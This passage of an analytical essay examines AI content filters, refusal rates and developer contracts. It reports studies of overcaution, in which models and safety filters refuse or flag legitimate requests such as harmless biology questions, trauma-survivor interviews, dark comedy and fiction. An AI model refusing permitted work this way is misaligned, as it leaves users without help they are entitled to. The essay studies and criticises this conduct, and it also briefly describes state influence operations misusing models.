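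Whiting's experience also bears on the worry about advice. He and his friend meant their bot as entertainment, but it received thousands of messages, and a significant number of the people writing were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others wrote of harming themselves. The founders voluntarily closed the bot. The project was tiny, and the account doesn't establish that the bot made anyone worse, but it does show that people will bring serious problems to a product its makers regard as entertainment. Rohrer had laughed at this part of OpenAI's argument.

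Chatbots that imitate the dead may be a special case. A speaker in Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process* argues that people have always imagined conversations with those they have lost, and that a chatbot makes the habit more literal. Barbeau's later remarks fit this. He told IFLScience that he felt closer to Pereira's memory than before, had no need to repeat the experience and would not go to the bot for guidance. His case is a poor test of the risk of dependence, however, because he chose to make only one bot and Rohrer's credits limited how long it could last.

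The evidence of attachment complicates OpenAI's case, because Replika's users were distressed by a company's changes to their companion, and GPT-4o's users by a company's decision to withdraw theirs. Amanda Pereira had foreseen this. If attachment is a reason to be careful about offering a companion, it also calls for care in withdrawing one. Ten days or less is very little time for users to say goodbye, although Project December's users at least knew that every bot had a limited lifespan.

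OpenAI has moved towards Rohrer's view on sexual conversation without quite adopting it. In 2025 it planned to let age-verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company dropped the plan in March 2026. The Blaze's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026) describes the delay as indefinite and says that OpenAI wanted empirical evidence first. The company added that it still believed in "treating adults like adults".

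## What tests show about content filters and limits on volume

OpenAI made Latitude filter its players' stories and wanted Rohrer to flag some of his users' conversations. These demands are reasonable only if software can identify harmful text without also flagging too much harmless text.

A filter gives each passage a score, usually between 0 and 1, for every kind of content it covers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's filter at the time, a small language model that produced eight scores. Five were for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three were for the worst forms of sexual content, hate and violence.

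Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter flags the text. Suppose a filter gives a real death threat 0.95 for violence, a duel in a novel 0.7, a veiled threat 0.6 and a recipe 0.01. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches both threats but also flags the duel. At 0.8, it no longer flags the duel but misses the veiled threat. No threshold gets all four right, because the duel scores higher than the veiled threat, and only a better filter could fix that.

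In March 2021 OpenAI announced that its filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and that it had set the filter to "err on the side of caution", which caused more false positives. OpenAI did not give the false positive rate. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) cites a positive statement containing the word "lesbian" that the filter marked unsafe.

Erring towards caution can be sensible. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, M how bad it is to miss a harmful text, and F how bad it is to flag a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above F / (F + M). That threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, but it falls to 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad, and the filter should then flag a lot of text that is almost certainly harmless.

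The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the filter flags a story. When OpenAI and Latitude agreed to send flagged stories to another model instead of stopping them, they reduced that harm without improving the filter.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags will be correct, even though it judges about 99% of all requests correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, there would be 999 wrong flags, and about 49% of all flags would be correct.

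The result depends heavily on how common the harmful content is. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts from OpenAI's users. In a separate random sample of traffic, 1.49% of texts had sexual content the filter was meant to catch. The table also applies the imaginary filter to those two rates.

| Harmful share of requests | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Flags that are right |
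|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.04% (self-harm) | 1% | 380 | 9,996 | 4% |
| 1.49% (sexual content) | 1% | 14,155 | 9,851 | 59% |

At one minute per flag, a person would need about 182 hours to check every flag in the first row, and more than 166 of those hours would go to harmless text. In a product like AI Dungeon, where staff could open a flagged story, checking harmless text also reduces innocent users' privacy.

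A user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag at the 1% rate (1 − 0.99^100), and just under 10% at the 0.1% rate. This assumes the errors are independent, which they rarely are. A horror writer gets wrong flags far more often than someone who asks for recipes, who may never see one. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests from a tenth of users and none from the rest, which still averages 1%. Then only about 10% of users get a wrong flag in 100 requests, but each of them gets about ten. A provider that punishes repeated flags would suspend these users.

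Wrong flags from all of a developer's users add up on the developer's account. If the users send 10,000 harmless requests a day, the developer can expect 100 wrong flags a day at the 1% rate and ten at the 0.1% rate. A provider that counts flags without dividing by the number of requests will therefore grow more suspicious of a product as it becomes more popular.

### Audits of moderation tools

Markov and colleagues tested their content filter on a set of public text. They measured the share of its flags that were right, averaged over all thresholds, so a perfect filter would score 1. Theirs scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.80 for hate, 0.76 for sexual content involving minors, 0.74 for violence, 0.62 for harassment and 0.61 for extremely graphic violence.

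These figures are relevant to OpenAI's ban on adult content, which the company had blamed on unreliable filtering nine months earlier. By 2022 its filter detected sexual writing very well. On the public test, it was worse at detecting sexual content involving minors, which everyone agreed to forbid. On OpenAI's own traffic, a version of the filter scored 0.91 for that category but only 0.44 for graphic violence.

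The researchers also investigated what the filter was reacting to. They deleted pieces of flagged examples for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which cut the average length from 722 characters to 16. After comparing these fragments with other companies' tools and keyword lists, they inferred that about 97% really were unsafe. That is reassuring for forum posts, but in a story, 16 characters can't show that a villain is speaking. The paper itself notes that the filter's rules label "I will kill you" as violence, though the line may be acceptable in fiction.

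Markov and colleagues worked for OpenAI, whereas Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five companies' moderation services from outside. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of text, half hateful and half harmless, that people had already labelled. The results below are for 50,000 online comments, and include only comments on which all the labellers agreed.

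| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% |

Google's service missed almost nothing because it flagged more than half of the harmless material. Amazon's did well on both kinds of error, so the trade-off between them doesn't excuse a poor filter. OpenAI's results also varied greatly with the material. On short, explicit posts, its service flagged 41.1% of the harmless ones and missed 8.9% of the hateful ones. On a collection with more implicit prejudice, those rates were 9% and 53.4%.

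Part of the problem was the choice of threshold. On that last collection, OpenAI's filter scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 81% of the time, but it classified only 67% of texts correctly. A different threshold would probably have produced fewer errors. A small developer without a labelled test set has little basis for choosing one, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give developers better guidance.

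The services also relied on words that name groups of people, such as "black". They tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. Ayfer's filter for Philosopher AI had the same fault in 2020, but he was working alone and using a word list.

Counselling conversations are closer to what a companion chatbot produces than online comments are, which makes comments a poor guide to how a filter will treat one. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation tools on transcripts of 258 counselling conversations, 154 of them good and 104 bad. Two of the researchers labelled harmful passages by hand, and each transcript went through each tool five times. OpenAI's tool flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, mostly because its rules treat specialised advice, which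 counsellors give, as unsafe.

All three tools did little better than guessing at telling a counsellor's harmful replies from harmless ones. OpenAI's tool caught 9% of the harmful replies, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. The average of each tool's accuracy on harmful replies and its accuracy on harmless ones was between 51% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. A small model that the researchers trained on counselling examples caught 51% of the harmful replies and had an average accuracy of 58%.

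The test is slightly unfair to the general tools, because they look for hate or sexual content and a dismissive counsellor may use neither. But OpenAI worried partly that open-ended companions would give bad advice to someone in distress, and this study suggests that a standard filter would seldom flag such advice. A developer who installs one meets the provider's requirement but does little to reduce that risk.

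### Refusals, grim subjects and fiction

A model may also refuse a request because its maker trained it to, even without a separate filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Another language model classified the responses as refusals or not. The collection's makers had removed toxic prompts, but some harmful ones may have remained, so these rates are upper limits on wrongful refusals. A developer who moves to an open-weight model avoids the provider's filter, but the model may still refuse some requests because of its training.

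Averages like these hide large differences between subjects and models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology questions, including 12 harmless ones asked five times each. In the standard version of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless questions. Over the whole set, which included riskier questions, it refused 97.2%, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 none. Amazon's Nova Pro also refused 0.6%, but 86.7% after one change in how the questions were framed. Twelve questions are too few to give a precise rate for biology in general, but they are enough to show that the choice of supplier can determine whether a product works at all.

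Accounts of real violence can cause the same problem. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often because they treated the survivors' descriptions as too graphic, even though the researchers had explained their purpose. Explicit language and African American English made refusal more likely, and one racial slur almost guaranteed it, though the speakers weren't using the slur as an insult. The refusals left much of what the survivors had said out of the analysis.

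The evidence is thinner for fiction. In 2024, Mahomed and colleagues had GPT write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the tool flagged a substantial portion of the synopses, and certain genres more than others, although broadcasters had already shown these plots to the public. But a synopsis of a murder may fit the filter's definition of violence. If so, the fault is in the definition, and a more accurate filter would flag even more of them.

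Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that moderation kept them from their usual material. One said that a model had refused to write dark jokes because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Another argued that writers moderate themselves by leaving out the bad parts. That is a fair point when a writer edits the output, but not for a public chatbot, where nobody edits the reply before the user reads it.

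More recent studies have found similar mistakes. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), at least one model flagged the request "make a sexy novel" under a rule about practical guidance for harmful behaviour, although the request contained no guidance. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) tested current models on tasks such as writing dialogue trees, characters and whole interactive stories. They reported that the models' creative abilities were maturing, but listed overzealous safety filters among the models' limitations.

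Getting models to discuss other people's fiction is now much easier. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books, half of which someone had formally tried to remove from an American school or library. Only 30 of 40,800 answers (0.07%) were refusals. The models instead added warnings, which were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books. A warning is a much less serious error than a refusal, though it would be odd in the middle of a story. The study counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and it didn't ask any model to write a scene like those in the books.

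There is good evidence that filters and models mishandle some fiction, but there is no general error rate. A developer of a story app can't assume that a rate from WildChat or online comments will apply to their app.

### What providers disclose about their own errors

Anthropic has published some of the most useful figures, for filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic for the previous version and a flag rate of 0.05% for the new one. They set the thresholds of several intermediate versions so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In one of these versions, a filter that needed little computing power checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better filter, so a false alarm by the first filter used extra computing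 time but didn't block the user.

The rates of 0.38% and 0.05% include correct flags as well as wrong ones, so the false-positive rates can't be higher. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has at most a 32% chance of a wrong flag with the old version and 5% with the new. Anthropic ran the new version on live traffic without letting it block anything, which is a good way to learn how a filter would affect ordinary users before it can block their requests.

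Few ordinary users are chemists, however. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the earlier version, reports false positives on 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the filter lacked the expertise to judge difficult chemistry and that a more capable one could do better.

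Anthropic accepted many more errors when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company explains that it deliberately sets its filters to catch requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

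This reasoning applies the cost formula with a very large M. It is sound for help with a biological weapon if the filter actually prevents such help, but it doesn't support an equally strict filter for sword fights, where a miss does little harm.

Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests and some of the triggers were presumably justified. The safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA's hardest questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The loss was much smaller on a test of longer practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, an older model passed 17.6% of those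 the safeguards diverted to it, and the overall rate was 22.0%. Anthropic has since said it is making the filters more precise.

For a developer, a switch to a weaker model is better than an error message, but the product's quality may drop even though the developer hasn't changed any code. Developers, like providers, also have a reason to prefer caution. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes them responsible for their users' compliance with the law, so they may also choose a low threshold and lose some customers.

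### The case for limiting volume

Caps on length and rate require no judgment about what a text means. They also restrict everyone equally, including honest users who want more text. The argument for them is that some harms, such as propaganda and spam, depend on quantity.

In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested how useful GPT-3 was for propaganda. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to the model for their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, and they tried it on six tasks. GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did well at expanding a headline into a medium-length story, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, though the rewriting test was small. It easily imitated the conspiracy theory QAnon. With a human operator, it took only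 minutes to produce messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups.

The remaining task tested persuasion. Survey respondents read five short messages about sanctions on China that GPT-3 had written, and the share opposed to sanctions doubled. The messages could change opinions in a survey, where everyone reads them, but a real campaign must first get people to read its messages. People had also selected the five messages, so the result doesn't show how persuasive GPT-3's unselected output would be.

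Ben Buchanan, one of the researchers, told Axios that GPT-3's real power was its ability to scale. That supports limiting how many messages one customer can generate much more than it supports limiting the length of each message, because GPT-3 was best at short messages, which any length cap would allow. CSET instead recommended going after the fake accounts that spread propaganda, rather than trying to work out who or what had written it.

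OpenAI came to doubt its length limits too. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company wrote that it had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3 and for malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It had since stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

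OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had capped output length because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot of long-form generation and found that the restrictions "had little effect on policy violations". It came to believe that short posts that boost misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI had simplified its rules for copywriting and article tools six weeks before publishing the footnote, possibly because of this finding.

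This is the closest thing to a direct test of a length cap, and the result counted against the cap. OpenAI also had little reason to make up such an admission. But the company published no figures, and it had said the pilot involved a small number of customers. If it chose careful firms, violations might have been rare with or without a cap. Counting violations also doesn't measure the flood of propaganda that length caps were meant to prevent, because each article might follow the rules on its own.

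OpenAI's later reports on the groups it has banned give a better idea of how propagandists use its models. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, said that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had found. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, describes groups that added AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. More and more of them seemed to use several companies' models. One was a Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News", which it had first described in 2024 and which was back a year later, using other companies' tools to make videos. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to the Russian project Rybar, which had used its models to write material for coordinated disinformation, according to Kohanets's *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked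 ChatGPT Misuse*.

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, which OpenAI published on 25 August 2026, is the most instructive case about length. It describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a website full of academic articles. The operators used ChatGPT for short posts and replies on social media. They didn't need it for the long articles, which they could copy. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with a false author. A cap on length would therefore have made no difference to this campaign. Most of the posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

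The threat reports are seriously limited as evidence about volume because they cover only operations that OpenAI caught, so they would omit even a large amount of text if nobody traced it. OpenAI also limited the rate of requests throughout, which might partly explain the absence of very large campaigns. Most of the people in the reports used ChatGPT directly, so their cases are little evidence about products built on the API.

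No published study seems to isolate the effect of a rate cap on misuse, and the only evidence on length caps is OpenAI's footnote. The claim that these caps reduce harm therefore rests on reasoning, which is fairly good for rate caps. If each user is limited to 50 replies a day, the owner of a bot that posts once a minute needs 29 accounts, and each one takes money or effort and is another chance to get caught. But someone playing a text adventure could use 50 replies in an evening, so the cap has to be high enough for devoted players, which makes it hinder bots less.

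A provider could measure how much the caps achieve by randomly assigning different limits to similar products for a few months, then comparing confirmed violations per thousand users and the number of honest users who hit the limit. OpenAI had hundreds of GPT-3 applications to compare, so it was better placed to try this than any outside researcher.

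## Notice, reasons and appeal: what contracts and law give a developer

If a filter makes a mistake, the contract determines how long the mistake can affect the developer and who pays for any losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer small developers a standard contract, which a developer can accept by using the API.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025 and were still current in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Developers who use Google's Gemini models accept both Google's general API terms (Google, 2021), which predate ChatGPT by a year, and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026), which build on them.

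The table's OpenAI entries rely mainly on the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. A newer version is dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the newer version's clauses on refunds and lost profits, which match the older text. It also gives the same liability cap and much the same grounds for suspension, but in a summary that a language model wrote and nobody checked.

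| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changed terms | 30 days for the usage policy of November 2026; 14 days for list prices | 30 days; none if the law has changed | At least 30 days; none for legal reasons or new functions |
| Grounds for immediate suspension | Legal requirement; any breach of the agreement or policies; security emergency | Reasonable belief in a breach by the developer or any user, a risk to the service, a legal bar or a material rise in cost; loss of a supplier Anthropic needs | Reasonable belief that the developer is in breach |
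| Notice of termination | 30 days to cure a material breach | 30 days, with or without a breach; none if the law forbids supply | None |
| Reasons given | Written notice of the breach before termination; none specified for suspension | Details of the breach before termination for breach; none specified for suspension | None specified |
| Appeal | Informal talks for 60 days, then arbitration | Informal talks for 45 days, then arbitration | Courts of Santa Clara County, California |
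| Refunds | None, unless the law or the agreement provides for one | Separate terms for prepaid credits | Google Cloud's billing terms |
| Liability cap | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 6 months' payments |

### Suspension matters more than termination

Thirty days' notice of termination protects developers less than it seems to, because a provider that suspects a breach can suspend the developer first. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a maximum length for a suspension, so a developer could spend the whole 30 days without access to the model while the contract is still in force. Both companies commit to making reasonable efforts to notify the developer and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but OpenAI may omit advance notice where that is reasonably necessary, and Anthropic doesn't commit to giving notice before the suspension.

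Anthropic can suspend a developer because of what any one user does. OpenAI's agreement includes a milder option, under which OpenAI can ask the developer to suspend the user's account and suspends it itself only if the developer fails to act promptly. Anthropic can also suspend a customer if supplying that customer would cost it materially more, so a developer can lose access to the model even if no one has broken a rule.

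Google gives developers the least protection. It can end the contract or withdraw an API "for any reason and at any time without liability". Two of its Gemini rules are particularly relevant to story games and companions. Apps with looser safety settings may need Google's review and approval, a limited version of the production review that OpenAI abandoned in 2022. Google also bars developers from using the API in products that people under 18 are likely to use. A fantasy game that becomes popular in schools could break that rule even if all its stories are suitable for children.

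Between 2023 and May 2025, OpenAI made it easier to suspend developers and harder to terminate their contracts. Under its *Business terms* (2023), OpenAI could suspend a developer for repeated or material violations of its policies, but it promised reasonable efforts to let the developer fix the problem first. By May 2025, it could suspend a developer for any violation and no longer made that promise. In 2023 it could also terminate the contract for repeated or material violations without a fixed notice period, whereas the later agreement gives the developer 30 days to cure a breach. Small developers probably lost more than they gained from these changes, because a suspension stops a product as completely as a termination does.

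Finding the current rules takes some work. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it revised on 13 November, override the main agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic says it emails customers when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy. Google advises developers to check its terms regularly.

### What a wrongful suspension is worth

Suppose a developer has paid Anthropic $2,000 a month for a year and earns $6,000 a month from the product. A mistaken two-month suspension would cost the developer $12,000 in revenue, and the developer would probably recover nothing. Anthropic excludes claims for lost revenue, lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and it disclaims liability for anything that follows from a suspension. The loss is below the $24,000 cap, but the cap only limits the total for losses that the developer is allowed to claim.

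Google's cap would be $12,000 in this example, and Google also excludes lost revenue. For a developer who launched a month ago, the cap would be one month's payments with any of the three. OpenAI lifts its limits for gross negligence and willful misconduct, but an unintentional filtering error is unlikely to be either.

The developer may also lose money they have already paid, because OpenAI's *Service credit terms* allow it to suspend or terminate a prepaid balance along with the account, as far as the law permits. OpenAI does refund unused prepayments when it ends the contract because someone claims that the service infringes their intellectual property.

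Customers with more bargaining power get better terms. In April 2026 the US government approved a version of the services agreement for federal buyers. Under it, OpenAI cannot suspend an agency merely for breaking a policy and must keep providing the service while a dispute is unresolved. If OpenAI discontinues a service, the agency gets a refund for whatever it has paid for but not used. Large private customers negotiate too. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff 76 days later, the maximum notice in the coding tool's contract.

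The federal terms partly reflect procurement law, and a government department is much less likely than an anonymous account to be running a spam operation. OpenAI would take a bigger risk by giving the same rights to everyone with a credit card. But that is a reason to find out who its customers are, and a small developer could reasonably offer to identify itself in return for better terms.

### Audits and mistaken suspensions

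Kevin Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 companies that make large AI models and found 127 distinct restrictions. Few restrictions were common to all the companies, so a developer who switched suppliers could find that the new one prohibited their product. Klyman also found that the companies alone decided what counted as acceptable use and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. The comparison is more than two years old. It covered written rules, so it doesn't show how often companies suspended developers or made mistakes.

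The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and what effects that had. The fall is partly due to new indicators and new companies, so it doesn't mean that each company disclosed less. The total score is also poor evidence about appeals, because most of its 100 indicators concern other subjects, such as training data. A developer choosing a supplier would need to know how many suspensions each company imposes, how many developers appeal and how many of them win.

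In June 2026 OpenAI admitted that an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts by mistake, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake*, which relays the company's post on X. OpenAI was restoring access and dealing with related subscription and credit problems. The post, as PulseAugur quotes it, mentions only "user accounts", so the suspensions may not have affected developers' API access.

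This kind of error is relatively easy to correct because many people complain at once, and the provider can find the common cause and reverse all the suspensions together. A developer whose product has been misjudged individually has to persuade someone to look at it, which is much harder if the provider hasn't explained what was wrong.

*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post, cites a Tom's Hardware report that the Argentine startup Belo lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts after what it described as a vague notice of a policy violation. This is Belo's description, and it doesn't establish that Anthropic was wrong. But if the notice was as vague as Belo claimed, Belo could neither correct the violation nor contest it.

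The same post compares three of Anthropic's public pages on enforcement. On one, Anthropic says it may warn, suspend or terminate. On another, it says it warns users about prompts that violate its policies. On the third, which covers a narrower subject, it promises a warning before suspension. A developer would have trouble relying on that promise, because it isn't in the commercial terms or the documents they incorporate, which together make up Anthropic's contract.

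### What California law adds

American law mostly holds businesses to the contracts they accept. California law governs Google's contract and, for customers outside Europe, Anthropic's. It adds to every contract a covenant of good faith and fair dealing, under which neither side may unfairly deprive the other of the contract's benefits. If a provider invented a breach to get rid of a developer who competed with it, the developer could argue that the provider had acted in bad faith.

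However, the covenant can't take away a right that the contract expressly grants. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a tenant asked to sublet part of its premises. The lease allowed the landlord to respond by ending it, and the landlord did so to collect the higher rent itself. California's supreme court found no bad faith, because the lease plainly allowed this. Google's right to withdraw an API for any reason is just as plain.

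A developer has a better argument where the contract requires a reasonable belief. An arbitrator could ask what Anthropic knew when it suspended the account and whether anyone had read the flagged text. But a reasonable belief can still be wrong, so a few bad transcripts would probably be enough to justify the suspension, even if the developer later proved they came from a tester trying to provoke the product.

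California also limits how far a company can protect itself from liability. Section 1668 of its Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer, the state supreme court held that this also covers clauses that only cap damages for willful injury. But it held that businesses can limit what they owe for a simple breach of contract. A mistaken suspension would usually be a breach of contract at most, so the cap in a provider's terms would survive unless the developer could prove something worse, such as a deliberate attempt by the provider to take the developer's customers.

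A judge may also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if one side imposed it unfairly and it is grossly one-sided. A click-through contract helps a developer show that the term was imposed unfairly, but courts are less sympathetic to businesses than to consumers, and a liability cap is an ordinary commercial term.

Time is likely to be a bigger problem for developers than legal doctrine. Anthropic's 45 days of informal talks would have lasted several times as long as Rohrer's notice, which was at most ten days. Neither Anthropic nor Google rules out asking a court for an injunction, so a developer who can't wait could seek an order to restore access while the dispute continues. But the developer would have to show a good chance of winning, and few hobbyists can pay a lawyer to argue that over a $2,000 monthly bill. Arbitration is also private, so if some developers have won, others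 may never learn which arguments worked.

### What European law adds

The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, gives businesses nearly all the protections a suspended developer would want. An online platform must give business users at least 15 days' notice of changed terms. If it suspends a business, it must state its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. If it terminates a business's access, it must state them 30 days before the termination takes effect. The 30-day period doesn't apply if the law requires faster action or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. Platforms that aren't small firms must also run an internal complaints system and name mediators for disputes they can't settle.

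A model API probably falls outside the regulation, which covers services that help businesses offer goods or services to consumers by bringing the two together, as an app store or a hotel booking site does. OpenAI's API supplies text that the developer uses in its own product, but it doesn't connect the developer with consumers. A developer could argue that the API makes a transaction with consumers possible, but by that reasoning the regulation would also cover electricity suppliers. The regulation more plausibly covers a store inside a chatbot, where the provider displays outside developers' products to its own users.

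In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that newer laws on digital services and markets had made much of it redundant. Those laws mainly concern platforms that connect people or host their content, so they leave the same gap for model APIs. A developer would need to check that the regulation still applies before relying on it.

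The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, is a closer fit in one respect, because it makes cloud companies help customers who want to switch. The contract can require at most two months' notice from the customer. The transition must normally finish within 30 days, and the provider must continue the service during that time. The law broadly defines the services it covers as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, so a hosted model arguably qualifies.

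Even so, the right belongs to customers who decide to leave, while a suspended developer wanted to stay. The customer can take data, which for a story app would mean saved prompts, logs and perhaps fine-tuning examples, but not the model, which remains the provider's property. Moving the data is easier than getting equally good stories afterward, because the new model may write worse ones from the same prompts.

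The Data Act also restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another. It presumes that a term is unfair if it allows the stronger party to end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, taking into account whether the other side can switch to a comparable service. This closely matches the developer's complaint. But the rule covers only terms about data access, data use and related obligations, which are not the main subject of a contract for generated text. A European developer could try the argument, perhaps against the clauses on stored conversations, but it would be risky to build a business that depends on winning.

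Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers (companies that build on those models) documentation of each model's capabilities, limitations and acceptable uses. The Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so since August 2026. Makers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

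This is a duty to inform. A provider must keep its documentation, including the description of its rules, up to date, but the act sets no notice period for changing those rules. It also doesn't oblige anyone to keep supplying a model, so a provider could close a developer's account on the same day it sends them complete documentation.

### The argument for immediate cut-off

Since the law mostly leaves the matter to providers, it is important whether they are right to reserve the power to act without warning. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

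1. The product is causing serious harm now.
2. Each day of notice would add to that harm.
3. The provider can stop it by withdrawing the model.
4. No milder step would stop it in time.

A provider seldom knows for certain that a product is causing harm, so it has to weigh the risk of suspending an honest developer against the risk of leaving a harmful product running. Its only evidence may be an automatic flag from a filter like the imaginary one in the previous section, whose flags are right 9% of the time. In that case, suspending the product during an investigation is worthwhile only if the daily harm from a guilty product would be more than about ten times the daily loss to an honest developer and its users. If a person has read the conversations and is 90% sure the product is causing harm, suspension is worthwhile once the harm exceeds a ninth of the loss.

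The length of the investigation doesn't affect the result as long as both losses grow steadily. But some of an honest developer's losses are immediate, such as customers who leave for good, so even a one-day wrongful suspension can be costly. A quick human check before suspension may therefore be worth more to the developer than a long notice period.

Suppose some users of an app are producing child sexual abuse material. The harm is grave enough to justify blocking a request on slight suspicion. Waiting would let them produce more, and a warning would give them time to destroy evidence. American law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, so a provider can't treat this as a private matter between itself and a customer.

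The provider can't prevent people from going elsewhere, as AI Dungeon's players could, but it can stop its own model from producing the material.

The argument's weak point is its claim that milder steps would fail. If the developer is honest and sends a separate identifier for each user, the provider can block the offending requests and users within minutes while everyone else continues. Closing the whole product is justified if the developer is complicit, ignores the problem, or has built the product so that nobody can tell offenders from other users. The argument therefore always supports blocking the material immediately, but it doesn't always support closing the product that quickly.

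Suppose a companion chatbot encourages attachment by telling lonely users that it will miss them whenever they try to log off. This is manipulative and probably harms some people, but others may enjoy the company and suffer no harm. Another week of this makes little difference to most users, though even an hour can matter for someone in a suicidal crisis.

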